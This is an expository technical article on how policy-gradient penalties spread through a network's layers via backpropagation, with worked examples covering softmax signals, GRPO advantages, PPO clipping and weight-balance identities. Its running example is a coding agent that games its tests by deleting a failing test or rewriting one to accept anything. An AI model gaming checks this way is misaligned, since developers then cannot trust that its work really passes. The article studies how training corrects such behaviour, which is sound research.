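# How backpropagation divides a policy-gradient penalty among the computations behind an action

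## Background: a network that chooses an action, and a penalty on it

Policy-gradient reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a neural network by trial and error. The network gives every available action a probability, and a computer draws one action at random according to those probabilities. An outside source, such as the rules of a game or a second model that grades answers, then provides a single number called the reward. Training makes the drawn action slightly more likely in that situation if the reward was good and slightly less likely if it was bad. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, these methods popularized training language models on human judgments.

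To make an action less likely, training has to change the network that produced it, and it could change many different parts of that network.

### The network and its policy

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described the standard layered network: input units at the bottom, output units at the top, and as many layers in between as the designer wants. Each unit above the input adds up the outputs of the units that feed into it, multiplying each by a weight, and passes the total through a fixed function f. For a unit j,

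total_j = Σ_i w_ji · y_i,  and  y_j = f(total_j).

The weights w are stored parameters that training changes. The network computes the outputs y, or activations, afresh for every input, one layer after another from bottom to top, in the forward pass. Units in the intermediate layers are called hidden units. The task fixes the network's inputs and desired outputs, but nobody specifies what the hidden units should represent.

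A network that chooses actions outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each possible action. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, which are positive and add up to one, with higher logits getting higher probabilities. OpenAI's *Intro to Policy Optimization* gives a small code example in which a network outputs logits and a function samples an action from the resulting distribution. The network, viewed as a mapping from situations to probabilities, is the policy, and π(a|s) is the probability it gives to action a in situation s. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The software appends each sampled token to the text and runs the forward pass again, so a 500-token answer is a sequence of 500 actions.

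The only random step in this procedure is sampling the action at the end. Given the same text and weights, the network's layers compute the same activations every time. This lets us use an exact method below where we would otherwise need a statistical one.

### The REINFORCE rule

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out the rule on which current methods still build. He named it REINFORCE, for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility". In plainer words, the change to a weight is a learning rate, times the advantage, times the rate at which the logarithm of the sampled action's probability rises with that weight:

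Δw = α · (r − b) · ∂ log π(a|s) / ∂w.

Here α is the learning rate, a small positive number, and r is the reward. The baseline b is a comparison level, such as the average reward. The advantage, A = r − b, is how much better or worse the action turned out than the baseline. The derivative at the end is called the "eligibility". If θ is the list of all the weights, the derivatives form the gradient ∇ log π(a|s), and the rule becomes Δθ = α · A · ∇ log π(a|s).

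The logarithm comes out of a short piece of calculus. The quantity to raise is the expected reward, Σ_a π(a|s) · r(a), and its derivative with respect to a weight is Σ_a r(a) · ∂π(a|s)/∂w. Since ∂π/∂w equals π · ∂ log π/∂w, the derivative can also take the form

Σ_a π(a|s) · r(a) · ∂ log π(a|s)/∂w,

which is an average over actions drawn from the policy itself. One draw therefore gives an estimate of it. The estimate is noisy and can point the wrong way, but it is right on average. Subtracting a baseline leaves that average alone, because the probabilities always add up to one and so Σ_a π · ∂ log π/∂w is zero. The only condition is that b must not depend on the action drawn. Williams proved that if all weights share one learning rate, the average update equals that rate times the gradient of expected reward. He added that the proof leaves open where a long run of such updates ends up, and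 that in simple cases it can end at an inferior action.

The sign of the advantage decides whether the sampled action becomes more or less likely, and the reward's own sign can mislead here. Lambert describes a common way of setting the baseline for language models, in which the trainer samples several answers to one prompt and compares each with the average of the others. Suppose four answers earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 1. The third answer has an advantage of 0 − 1 = −1, and each of the others has 1 − 2/3 = +1/3. Nobody gave the third answer a negative reward, yet the update pushes its probability down. A penalty of size p, in what follows, means an advantage of −p, and the rule for it is

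Δw = −α · p · ∂ log π(a|s)/∂w.

The penalty p is a single number that multiplies the derivative with respect to every weight. Doubling p doubles the change to every weight, so the proportions between the changes stay the same. For a single sampled action, then, the derivatives, not the size of the penalty, determine which part of the network changes most.

### What backpropagation computes

One could estimate the derivatives by raising one weight slightly, running the forward pass again and measuring the change in the log-probability. For example, the smallest network with both an early and a late weight has one of each. If the early weight is 0.5 and the late weight is 2, an input of 1 is multiplied by the early weight to give a hidden activation of 0.5, which is multiplied by the late weight to give a score of 1. If the network chooses between two actions and the probability of the first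 is 1/(1 + e^(−score)), that probability is about 73%. Raising the early weight by 0.001 raises the log-probability by about 0.00054, four times as much as the 0.00013 from the same change to the late weight. If the computer draws this action and a penalty of size 1 follows, REINFORCE with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the early weight by 0.054 and the late one by 0.013, which reduces the action's probability from 73% to 71%.

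This method needs an extra forward pass for every weight, and large language models have billions of weights. Backpropagation gets all the derivatives from one forward pass and one backward pass. The backward pass starts at the output, where each score's effect on the final quantity is easy to calculate, and uses the chain rule to calculate each layer's effects from those of the layer above. Rumelhart and colleagues, who credited David Parker and Yann Le Cun with finding variants independently, applied backpropagation to an error, half the squared difference between the network's outputs and the desired ones.

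In reinforcement learning there is no desired output to compute an error from. Williams showed that the log-probability of the sampled action can replace the error. As long as only the output units are random, backpropagation through the deterministic units below them gives the eligibility of every weight in the network. OpenAI's tutorial does this in two lines of code, which multiply the log-probability by a number that scores the outcome, flip the sign, and pass the result to ordinary training software as if it were an error. The tutorial also warns that this pseudo-error does not measure performance, so a drop in it does not mean the policy has improved.

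Backpropagation applies to the early layers too, and an experiment from 1986 shows how it can shape them. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a five-layer network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, which together yielded 104 facts such as "Colin has aunt Jennifer". They trained it on 100 of the facts, and it got the other four right. In the first hidden layer, one unit distinguished the English people from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The input contained none of these features explicitly, and derivatives passed back from the output were enough for the network to learn them. But this was a small network that started from random weights. The early layers of a trained language model already hold useful features, and this experiment doesn't show how much a penalty would change them.

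### Which action, and which part of the network

Credit assignment is the problem of working out what to change when the only feedback is a judgment of the result. "Credit" here includes blame. Tavakoli's *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning* divides the problem in two. Temporal credit assignment concerns which actions in a sequence deserve credit for the outcome, while structural credit assignment concerns which components inside the system deserve credit for producing a given action. For example, if an agent works through 300 steps on a piece of software and the result fails, finding the step that caused the failure is a temporal problem, and finding the weights that led to that step is a structural one.

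Most writing on credit assignment in reinforcement learning is about time. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the temporal problem to Marvin Minsky's work of 1961 and leaves out the structural one. The simplest method gives every step the same blame. Williams extended REINFORCE to whole episodes this way and found it especially slow. A refinement in OpenAI's tutorial counts only the rewards that come after an action, since an action cannot have caused earlier ones. In language-model training, as Lambert explains, several methods attach one advantage to every token of an answer, whereas proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses an additional network to estimate a separate value for each token. All of these methods determine the number used for each token in the update.

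Once a token has been assigned a reward or penalty, the structural problem is how to divide it among the network's units. The original REINFORCE did this without backpropagation. Every unit was random and received the same reward, and each adjusted its weights according to how its own random variations had coincided with good and bad rewards. Gupta, Mihucz and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Credit Assignment in Neural Networks using Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as treating each unit as an agent. The method ignores the known connections between units, which makes its updates noisy. Chung (2020), in *Learning by Competition of Self-Interested Reinforcement Learning Agents*, calls it impractical for deep networks because a single signal has to evaluate all the units' behavior together. Backpropagation uses the known connections, and *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* (2026)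 still gives it as the standard example of structural credit assignment.

If a language model writes out its plan before acting, each token of the plan is sampled and receives an advantage. A plan that exists only in the activations behind one token receives no advantage, so a penalty on that token can change the computation that produced the plan only through the derivatives.

### Where the correction lands

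Suppose a coding agent in training deletes a failing test so that the remaining tests pass, and its developers penalize the deletion. The penalty might weaken whatever computation in the network leads the agent to seek passing tests by any available means. Or it might make the agent less likely to delete tests but leave that computation unchanged, so that the agent could still use another trick, such as rewriting the test to accept anything. Developers who use penalties to shape a system's goals need to know which of these happens, but people argue for each by guessing which computations the penalty changes.

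One guess is that the penalty mostly changes the late layers. Those layers set the logits directly, so a small change there is enough to make one action less likely, while the earlier computation, which feeds many other actions too, can stay much as it is. The other guess is that the penalty changes everything that contributed to the action. Backpropagation reaches every weight on the way to the action, so if the computation that represents the aim helped raise the probability of the deletion, its weights have nonzero derivatives and the penalty weakens that computation too.

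Either guess can be right for the network with two weights. With an early weight of 0.5 and a late weight of 2, the early weight changed four times as much as the late one. Swapping the two values leaves the network's probabilities the same for every input, because the score depends only on the product of the weights. But after the swap, the same penalty lowers the late weight by 0.054 and the early one by 0.013, so the division depends on more than the weights' depth and the network's behavior.

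When a penalty lowers the log-probability of an action in a real network, the question is therefore how much of the drop comes from changes to the last layers, which select the action, and how much comes from changes to the earlier computations that hold a plan or a goal.

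## What the penalty does to the action probabilities

The backward pass begins at the logits, which are the scores the network gave to deleting the test and to every other action it could have taken. We need to know how the penalty affects these scores before we can trace the penalty into the weights.

### The signal at the logits

Write z_k for the logit of action k. The softmax sets π(k) = e^(z_k) / Σ_b e^(z_b), so the log-probability of the sampled action a is

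log π(a) = z_a − log Σ_b e^(z_b).

The first term rises one for one with z_a and ignores the other logits. The derivative of the second term with respect to z_k is e^(z_k) divided by the sum, which is π(k) again. Therefore

∂ log π(a)/∂z_k = 1[k = a] − π(k),

where the indicator 1[k = a] equals 1 for the sampled action and 0 for every other. Multiplying by an advantage of −p gives the error signal at the logits: −p · (1 − π(a)) for the sampled action, and +p · π(k) for each other action k. A penalty pushes the sampled logit down by whatever probability the policy had left for the alternatives, and pushes every other logit up in proportion to that action's current probability. The pushes add up to zero.

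The gradient bandit, the simplest learner that uses this rule, has no network. It stores one score per action and, after each reward, adds the learning rate times the signal to the scores. McGill University's lecture slides *Gradient-Bandit Algorithms* (2023) give the full derivation. In a language model, training can change the logits only through the weights, which also affect the logits in other situations. The figures below are therefore exact for a gradient bandit but only a guide for a network.

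### Where the lost probability goes

Suppose the coding agent has three options. It deletes the failing test with probability 0.7, rewrites the test to accept anything with probability 0.2, and fixes the bug with probability 0.1. (A language model would need many tokens for each option, but treating each as a single action keeps the arithmetic short.) If the agent deletes the test and is penalized, and the learning rate times p is 1, the three logits change by −0.3, +0.2 and +0.1. The last column of the table shows what happens if the agent is penalized for fixing the bug instead, starting from the same probabilities.

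| Action | Before | After a penalty on deleting | After a penalty on fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the test | 0.700 | 0.594 | 0.832 |
| Rewrite the test | 0.200 | 0.280 | 0.144 |
| Fix the bug | 0.100 | 0.127 | 0.024 |

The penalty makes deleting the test less likely, and about three quarters of the lost probability goes to the other cheat, rewriting the test. Rewriting gains the most even though it received no reward, because it was already the second most likely action.

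Part of this comes from the softmax. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that lowering a single logit spreads its lost probability over the other actions in proportion to what they already had. Lowering only the first logit by 0.3 would give 0.634, 0.244 and 0.122, with rewriting still exactly twice as likely as fixing. The actual signal also raises the other two logits, and raises rewriting's more, so the ratio grows from 2 to about 2.2. The first penalty has mostly moved probability from one trick to another, and the probabilities will shift again if the agent later samples the rewritten test and the developers penalize that too.

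In the last column, a penalty on the unlikely third action raises the logits of both other actions, yet the second action's probability falls from 0.200 to 0.144. This happens because the softmax depends only on differences between logits, and the second action's logit rose by 0.2 while the most likely action's rose by 0.7. A penalty can therefore make the policy more or less varied. Wang and colleagues measure variety by entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. Penalizing the most likely action raises the entropy from 0.80 to 0.93, and penalizing the least likely action lowers it to 0.52.

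### Confident and unlikely actions

Because of the factor 1 − π(a), the signal shrinks as the penalized action's probability rises. One penalized draw of an action with probability 0.99 sends a signal of 0.01p to its logit, while a draw at probability 0.05 sends 0.95p, which is 95 times as much. The signal at 0.99 is small because the log-probability is saturated, meaning it is so close to its maximum of zero that a small change in the logit hardly affects it.

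With two actions and the learning rate times p again equal to 1, a gradient bandit needs two penalized draws to lower an action's probability from 0.75 to below 0.5, and about fifty if the probability starts at 0.99. At least per sample, the policy is therefore slowest to correct the bad actions it is most likely to choose.

Unlikely actions get a strong correction when they occur, but they seldom occur. Suppose a trainer penalizes an action by p every time the policy samples it and leaves all other draws alone. The average signal to that action's logit is then the chance of the draw times the signal from it:

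−p · π(a) · (1 − π(a)).

Over 1,000 draws, that adds up to about 10p for an action at 0.99, 48p for one at 0.05 and 250p for one at 0.5. The average approaches zero as the action's probability approaches 0 or 1. *ReCo* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same product, π(1 − π), to measure how open a token choice still is, and scales its updates by that product so that settled choices get less weight.

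The learning signal also nearly disappears for good actions when their probability is very small. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a one-prompt problem in which the starting policy gives the best response a probability of at least one in six. When REINFORCE runs with exact averages, and so without sampling noise, expected reward rises at every step, but for a long stretch the best response becomes less likely, until its learning signal almost disappears. The number of steps needed to recover grows exponentially as the target gets closer to the best possible reward. Because the problem was chosen to produce this failure, it proves that the failure can occur but doesn't show how often it does. For a penalized action, the same formula means that repeated penalties make it rare without removing it, and each further reduction comes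 more slowly.

### Baselines and groups

Subtracting a baseline from the reward changes which draws produce most of the correction, but not the average correction. Suppose again that an action has probability 0.99. Its reward is −1, every other action's reward is 0, and the baseline is the average reward, −0.99. Drawing the bad action now gives an advantage of only −0.01 and a signal to its logit of −0.0001. One draw in a hundred is a different action, which has an advantage of +0.99 and pushes the bad action's logit down by 0.98. The average downward push is still 0.0099, but 99% of it comes from these rare draws. If a batch contains none of them, the bad action's probability barely changes.

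Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Park and colleagues call a standard method for training language models, builds its baseline from a group of answers to one prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation.

If one answer of eight gets a reward of −1 and the others get 0, the mean is −0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The penalized answer then has an advantage of about −2.65, and each of the other seven has about +0.38. Each answer's advantage applies to all its tokens. According to *OR Else* (2026), these values depend on how the software computes the standard deviation. Dividing by seven instead of eight inside the square root would give −2.47 and +0.35.

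Dividing by the standard deviation removes the penalty's size. A reward of −10 for the one bad answer gives the same −2.65, because the mean and the standard deviation grow along with it. (Adam, a common optimizer, is largely insensitive to that size as well, for a different reason.) What counts in GRPO is how many answers in the group earned the penalty:

| Penalized answers out of 8 | Advantage of each penalized answer | Advantage of each other answer | Standard deviation |
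|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.65 | +0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | −1.73 | +0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | −1.00 | +1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | −0.38 | +2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

When all eight answers receive the same penalty, each reward equals the mean, so the signal is zero. The software adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. A model that cheats in 99% of its answers would cheat in all eight about 92% of the time, and GRPO would change nothing in those groups, however large the penalty.

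*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves a compact form of this for rewards with two possible values, such as right and wrong. GRPO's update for a prompt equals the difference between the average log-probability gradients of the right and wrong answers, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards (the last column above). The paper estimates that on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, 44% of groups of eight answers are all right or all wrong and so produce no update. A variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by the standard deviation, so its advantages in the first row would be −0.875 and +0.125, and they would grow with the penalty.

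Suppose all eight answers open with the same sentence, such as a stated plan to get the tests to pass, and diverge only afterwards. The shared tokens follow the same text in each answer, so their gradients are identical and cancel in the formula's subtraction. The cancellation is exact only for answers of equal length, because standard GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by its length. Still, a group comparison mostly corrects the tokens after the answers diverge, and the penalty does little or nothing to correct a written plan they all share.

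### What clipping changes

Sampling answers is expensive, so trainers often take several gradient steps on one batch. After the first step the policy is no longer the one that produced the batch, and repeated steps can push it too far. PPO limits this with the ratio ρ between the action's current probability and its probability when the computer sampled it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximize

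min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it, and ε is a small number such as 0.2. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, this version averaged 0.82 with ε = 0.2. The version with no limit averaged −0.39.

For a penalized action, the signal is the one derived earlier multiplied by ρ, as long as ρ is above 0.8. Below 0.8 the objective is flat, so the signal from that action is zero. Clipping has no effect on the first step, where ρ equals 1, so it never has an effect when training takes only one step per batch. GRPO normally includes the same clipping.

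Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) point out in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* that the threshold does not stop a single step from overshooting. The first penalty lowered the probability of deleting the test from 0.7 to 0.594, a ratio of 0.85, which is still inside the range. A second step on the same sample lowers it to 0.459, a ratio of 0.66, well past the limit. The third step is the first to get no gradient. Learning rates for language models are far smaller than the one in this example, so their steps usually overshoot by much less.

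PPO uses an additional network to predict future reward. If that prediction already includes the penalty, the advantage of the bad action is close to zero, for the same reason as with the average-reward baseline.

### What the earlier layers receive

The signal for a sampled action separates into a size and a contrast:

−p · (1 − π(a)) × (1 for the sampled action, −π(k)/(1 − π(a)) for each other action k).

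For the deleted test this is −0.3p × (1, −2/3, −1/3). The size scales every weight's correction equally, as p alone does. A confident policy therefore gets a smaller correction everywhere, and confidence alone is no reason to expect the late layers to change more than the early ones. Clipping also changes the size, either scaling a token's whole correction or removing it. The contrast compares the sampled action with a weighted average of the alternatives, and backpropagation carries that comparison through the network.

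Trainers sometimes add other terms to the objective, such as one that keeps the policy close to an earlier version of itself and one that rewards variety in its actions. If the policy shares weights with PPO's reward predictor, the predictor's errors also produce gradients in the shared layers. None of these gradients contains information about why the penalty was given.

A developer might penalize the deletion because it hid a bug or because the test file belonged to another team. If the activations and p are the same in both cases, the earlier layers receive the same numbers, one for each logit, and no other information about the penalty.

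## How the chain rule passes the penalty to activations and weights

The chain rule starts from the sensitivities of log π(a) to the logits. When the coding agent deletes the test, these are 0.3 for deleting, −0.2 for rewriting and −0.1 for fixing the bug. The factor −p only scales the results, so we can leave it out until the end.

### One layer, backwards

A layer computes its weighted totals as y = Wx, where x is the list of incoming activations, y is the list of totals, and W is the matrix of weights, with W_ij leading from input j to output i. Suppose the backward pass has already computed δ_i, the sensitivity of log π(a) to y_i, for every output i.

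Each input affects every output. Raising x_j slightly raises y_i by W_ij times as much, so the chain rule gives

∂ log π(a)/∂x_j = Σ_i W_ij · δ_i.

In matrix notation this is Wᵀδ, where the transpose Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. The backward pass multiplies by Wᵀ where the forward pass multiplied by W.

A single weight affects only one output. Raising W_ij slightly raises y_i by x_j times as much, so

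∂ log π(a)/∂W_ij = δ_i · x_j.

The outer product δxᵀ is the matrix of all these products. The correction to a weight therefore depends on how much the action depended on the total that the weight feeds and how active the weight's input was. If the input was zero, the weight doesn't change.

An activation function usually sits between two such layers. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. Backpropagation multiplies the sensitivity by the function's slope, which for ReLU is 1 if the total was positive and 0 if it was negative.

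A small network for the coding agent illustrates these points. It has two inputs, with values 1 and 3, and two hidden ReLU units. The "shortcut unit" has incoming weights 0.5 and 0.5, so it outputs 2. Its outgoing weights to the logits for deleting, rewriting and fixing are 0.97, 0.35 and 0. The "repair unit" has incoming weights 1 and −1, so its weighted sum is −2, and it is off and outputs 0. Its outgoing weights to the same logits are −1, 0 and 1. The logits are therefore 1.94, 0.70 and 0, which give probabilities of about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

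The shortcut unit's outgoing weights have gradients of 2 × 0.3, 2 × (−0.2) and 2 × (−0.1), or 0.6, −0.4 and −0.2. The gradient with respect to the unit's output is 0.97 × 0.3 − 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.221. Its incoming weights therefore have gradients of 0.221 and 0.663. The second is three times the first only because its input was three times as active.

The sensitivity to the repair unit's output is −0.4, which is larger in magnitude. If that unit were on, it would make deleting the test less likely and fixing the bug more likely. But its output is zero, so its outgoing weights get no gradient, and its slope is zero, so its incoming weights get none either. The penalty therefore weakens the unit that made deletion more likely but does not help turn on the repair unit.

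### What a layer's share is

A small change to the weights changes log π(a) by roughly the sum, over all weights, of the gradient times the change. Plain gradient descent with a penalty changes each weight by −αp times its gradient, so

Δ log π(a) ≈ −α · p · Σ_ℓ ‖G_ℓ‖²,

where G_ℓ is the table of gradients for layer ℓ and ‖G_ℓ‖² is the sum of their squares, or the squared norm. A layer's share of the update is its part of that sum:

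share_ℓ = ‖G_ℓ‖² / Σ_m ‖G_m‖².

The learning rate and the penalty cancel out of each layer's share, and the shares add up to one. Shares can also be computed for single weights, units or blocks of layers. When a layer processes one input, its gradient is the outer product δxᵀ, so the squared norm is ‖δ‖² · ‖x‖². A transformer applies the same weights at every position in the text, so its gradients are sums of such products. In the small network, the squared norm is 0.14 × 4 = 0.56 for the upper layer and 0.221² × 10 = 0.49 for the lower layer, so their shares are 53% and 47%.

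The closest published measure is loss change allocation, introduced in *LCA* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2019). It multiplies each weight's movement in a training step by the gradient of the loss on the whole training set, then sums the products by layer. *Understanding Layer-wise Contributions in Deep Neural Networks through Spectral Analysis* (2021) divides the fall in training loss among layers in a similar way.

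Lan and colleagues trained image classifiers and found that only 50% to 58% of the weights helped to reduce the loss in an average step. In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 images, the first and last layers increased the loss overall. A layer's share, as defined above, can't be negative, because every term is a square. Their results differ because their updates came from batches and carried momentum from earlier steps, while the loss covered all the training data. The share describes only the effect of one penalty on the penalized action. In a real batch, corrections from other samples can reduce or reverse a layer's contribution.

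The share is also only a first-order quantity, meaning it treats the gradient as constant during the step. Over whole training runs, Lan and colleagues found that first-order sums overstated the fall in loss by between 75% and about 4,250%. When they combined the gradients at the beginning, middle and end of each step, the error dropped below 0.3%. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) adds a second-order term for the same reason. Reinforcement learning for language models usually takes much smaller steps. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) writes out the first-order change in a model's log-probabilities, with a remainder that grows with the squares of the learning rate and the gradient norm. Tomihari considers the remainder negligible because trainers use small learning rates and often cap the size of the gradient, which is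 a reasonable argument but not a measurement.

### A goal, a plan and a score

The smallest network with room for a goal and a plan is a chain of three weights:

goal = w1 · x,  plan = w2 · goal,  logit = w3 · plan.

The only other action has a logit fixed at 0. Calling these numbers a goal and a plan is a simplification, but the order is right, because the plan depends on the goal and the action depends on both.

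Let x = 1, w1 = 2, w2 = 0.5 and w3 = 1. The logit is their product, 1, and the probability of the action is 0.731, so the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the logit is 0.269. The gradient for each weight is 0.269 times the product of the other two weights, which gives 0.134 for the goal weight w1, 0.538 for the plan weight w2 and 0.269 for the last weight w3. Dividing each squared gradient by the sum of the squares gives shares of 4.8%, 76.2% and 19.0%. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a penalty of 1, the step reduces the probability from 73.1% to 70.3%. The log-probability falls by 0.0389, compared with a first-order prediction of 0.0380.

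The plan weight gets most of the update, although it is neither the earliest nor the latest, because it is the smallest. In a chain, each weight's gradient equals the sensitivity to the logit times the logit divided by that weight, so its share is proportional to one over its square. Moving the same three values around moves the shares with them:

| Goal weight | Plan weight | Last weight | Share of goal weight | Share of plan weight | Share of last weight |
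|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.8% | 76.2% | 19.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 76.2% | 4.8% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.8% | 19.0% | 76.2% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Like the two-weight network and its swapped version, all four chains give the same probabilities for every value of x.

Activation sensitivities at successive layers each measure the whole effect at a different point along the route, so they can't be added up as shares of the penalty. In the first row, the sensitivity is 0.134 for the goal and 0.269 for the plan, but the goal acts only through the plan. Lowering the goal by 0.1 lowers the plan by 0.05, and the log-probability falls by 0.0134 whether one calculates it from the goal or from the plan, so adding the two would count the same effect twice. The weight shares can be added because training can change w1 without changing w2, and to first order the effects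 of those separate changes add up.

The goal weight's share also shows how far a penalty carries over to other tricks. Suppose that in another situation the same goal leads the agent to rewrite a test, through a separate plan weight and last weight with the same values as those for deletion. A penalty on deletion can affect rewriting only through the shared goal weight. To first order, the fall in rewriting's log-probability is the fall in deletion's multiplied by the goal weight's share. With the weights in either row, one penalty lowers deletion from 73.1% to 70.3%. Rewriting falls to 73.0% with the weights in the first row and to 70.9% with those in the second.

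### The same total at every layer

The rule that small weights get large corrections comes from an identity that also holds for wide networks. Take a network of ReLU layers without biases, which are constants added to a unit's total. Multiply every weight in a layer by its gradient and add up the products:

Σ_ij W_ij · δ_i · x_j = Σ_i δ_i · y_i.

The right-hand side is the total of each output times its sensitivity. Because the sensitivities to the inputs are Wᵀδ, the total of each input times its sensitivity comes to the same number. A ReLU doesn't change that number either, since its output always equals its slope times its total. So the sum of weight times gradient is the same for every layer. At the logits, it equals

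T = z_a − Σ_k π(k) · z_k,

which is how far the sampled action's logit lies above the policy's average logit. In the small network, the upper layer gives 0.97 × 0.6 − 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.442, and the lower layer gives 0.5 × 0.221 + 0.5 × 0.663 = 0.442. In the chain, each weight times its gradient is 0.269.

In *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) proved the identity for any set of weights that exactly separates the inputs from the outputs. They also proved it for each hidden unit, where the incoming and outgoing weights have equal totals. They used it to explain a failure in pruning, which shrinks a network by deleting low-scoring weights. Some pruning methods score a weight by its value times its gradient. Because every layer has the same total, the weights of a large layer get low scores on average, and these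 methods can delete the largest layer entirely.

For a penalty, the identity sets a minimum on the size of each layer's gradient. A sum of products cannot exceed, in absolute value, the product of the norms of its two factors, so ‖G_ℓ‖ is at least |T|/‖W_ℓ‖. A layer with small weights must therefore have a large gradient whenever T is far from zero. In the chain, where each layer has one weight, the gradient's size equals this minimum.

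In wider layers, the minimum squared gradient norm can be far below the actual value. In the small network, the squared norm of the weights is 2.5 for the lower layer and 3.06 for the upper one, which gives minimum squared gradient norms of 0.078 and 0.064. The actual values are 0.49 and 0.56, so the upper layer has the larger share despite its lower minimum. Comparing the sizes of two layers' weights is therefore not enough to tell which will change more.

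Halving all the lower weights in one network and doubling all the upper ones leaves every output unchanged, because scaling a ReLU's input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor. But the lower gradients double and the upper ones halve, so the lower layer's share of the update rises from 47% to 93%. A large enough factor could give either layer almost the whole update, so the division depends on how training has distributed the size of the weights between the layers.

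### Whether training evens out the weights

*Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) shows that training preserves one feature of that distribution in networks with linear or ReLU activations. Under gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the sum of a hidden unit's squared incoming weights minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights never changes. Summing over a layer's units shows that the difference between the squared norms of neighboring layers also stays constant.

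The proof relies on the identity. Under a penalty, each weight moves at the rate −p times its gradient, so the squared norm of each layer changes at the rate

d‖W_ℓ‖²/dt = −2 · p · T.

T is the same for all layers, so their squared norms change at the same rate and the differences between them stay fixed. This holds for each sample separately, so it also holds for any mixture of rewards and penalties.

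Du and colleagues tested this with ordinary small steps on a three-layer ReLU network and 1,000 data points. When the three layers started with squared norms of about 0.1 each, they ended at 42.90, 43.76 and 43.68 after 10,000 steps. When they started at about 10, 1 and 0.1, they ended at 55.50, 45.65 and 45.46. The first layer's squared norm stayed roughly 9 or 10 above the others, but this difference was small relative to the layers' final sizes. This is why networks that start with small random weights tend to end up with layers of similar size. Similar weights in a chain receive similar shares of the update, so with ten equal weights, the last would receive 10% and the nine earlier ones would together receive 90%.

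The same result shows that repeated penalties remove the smallest weight in an unbalanced chain first. If the penalties continue in tiny steps until the logit reaches zero, where the policy is indifferent between the action and its rival, all three squared weights fall by equal amounts, so the smallest weight reaches zero before the others. If the goal, plan and last weights start at 2, 0.5 and 1, the plan weight falls to 0, the goal weight only to 1.94 and the last weight to 0.87. The network no longer prefers the action but keeps 97% of its goal weight. If the weights start at 0.5, 2 and 1, the goal weight falls to zero instead, which also disables every other plan that depends on this goal. If all three weights start at 1, they shrink together, and the logit approaches zero without ever reaching it.

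### Where the identity and the balance fail

The identity concerns a single gradient, so it holds at any moment in training and for any step size or optimizer. But it does depend on the design of the network. Biases break the equality between layers. Tanaka and colleagues give the corrected version, in which a layer's total equals the output total minus the contributions of all biases from that layer upward. Suppose that in the chain the goal supplies half of the plan's value and a bias supplies the other half, with w2 = 0.25 and a bias of 0.5. The last weight still has a total of 0.269, but the goal and plan weights have only 0.134 each. (Balance survives this change, if one counts the bias among a unit's incoming weights.)

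The identity also fails for smooth activation functions, such as the GELU in many language models, because their output doesn't equal the slope times the total. The attention, skip connections and normalization in transformers each need their own treatment.

Balance is more fragile because it also depends on the path of training, and a step of finite size is enough to disturb it. In the two-weight network with an early weight of 0.5 and a late weight of 2, the squares of the weights differ by 3.75. One penalty of size 1 at a learning rate of 0.1 reduces this gap to 3.747, and the algebra shows that any moderate step reduces it in this network. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) describes the violation as systematic. *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) proves under certain assumptions that the error grows with the square of the step size. In *Conservation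 Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability* (2026), the drift was below 0.003% with very small steps.

Large steps can substantially change the balance between weights. At the "edge of stability", steps are large enough to make the weights overshoot and oscillate. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026) analyzed a two-weight network at this edge in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*. They found that the oscillation pushes the weights toward equal size but usually ends before they reach it.

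Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, also narrows the gap between layers. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) derives, for a broad class of layered models, that with decay rate λ and tiny steps, the gap after time t is e^(−2λt) times the original gap. In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) added a term for finite steps, which increases the relative size of whichever group of weights has the larger gradients. Their formula closely matched measurements on VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier. With strong enough weight decay, the gap shrank exponentially toward zero.

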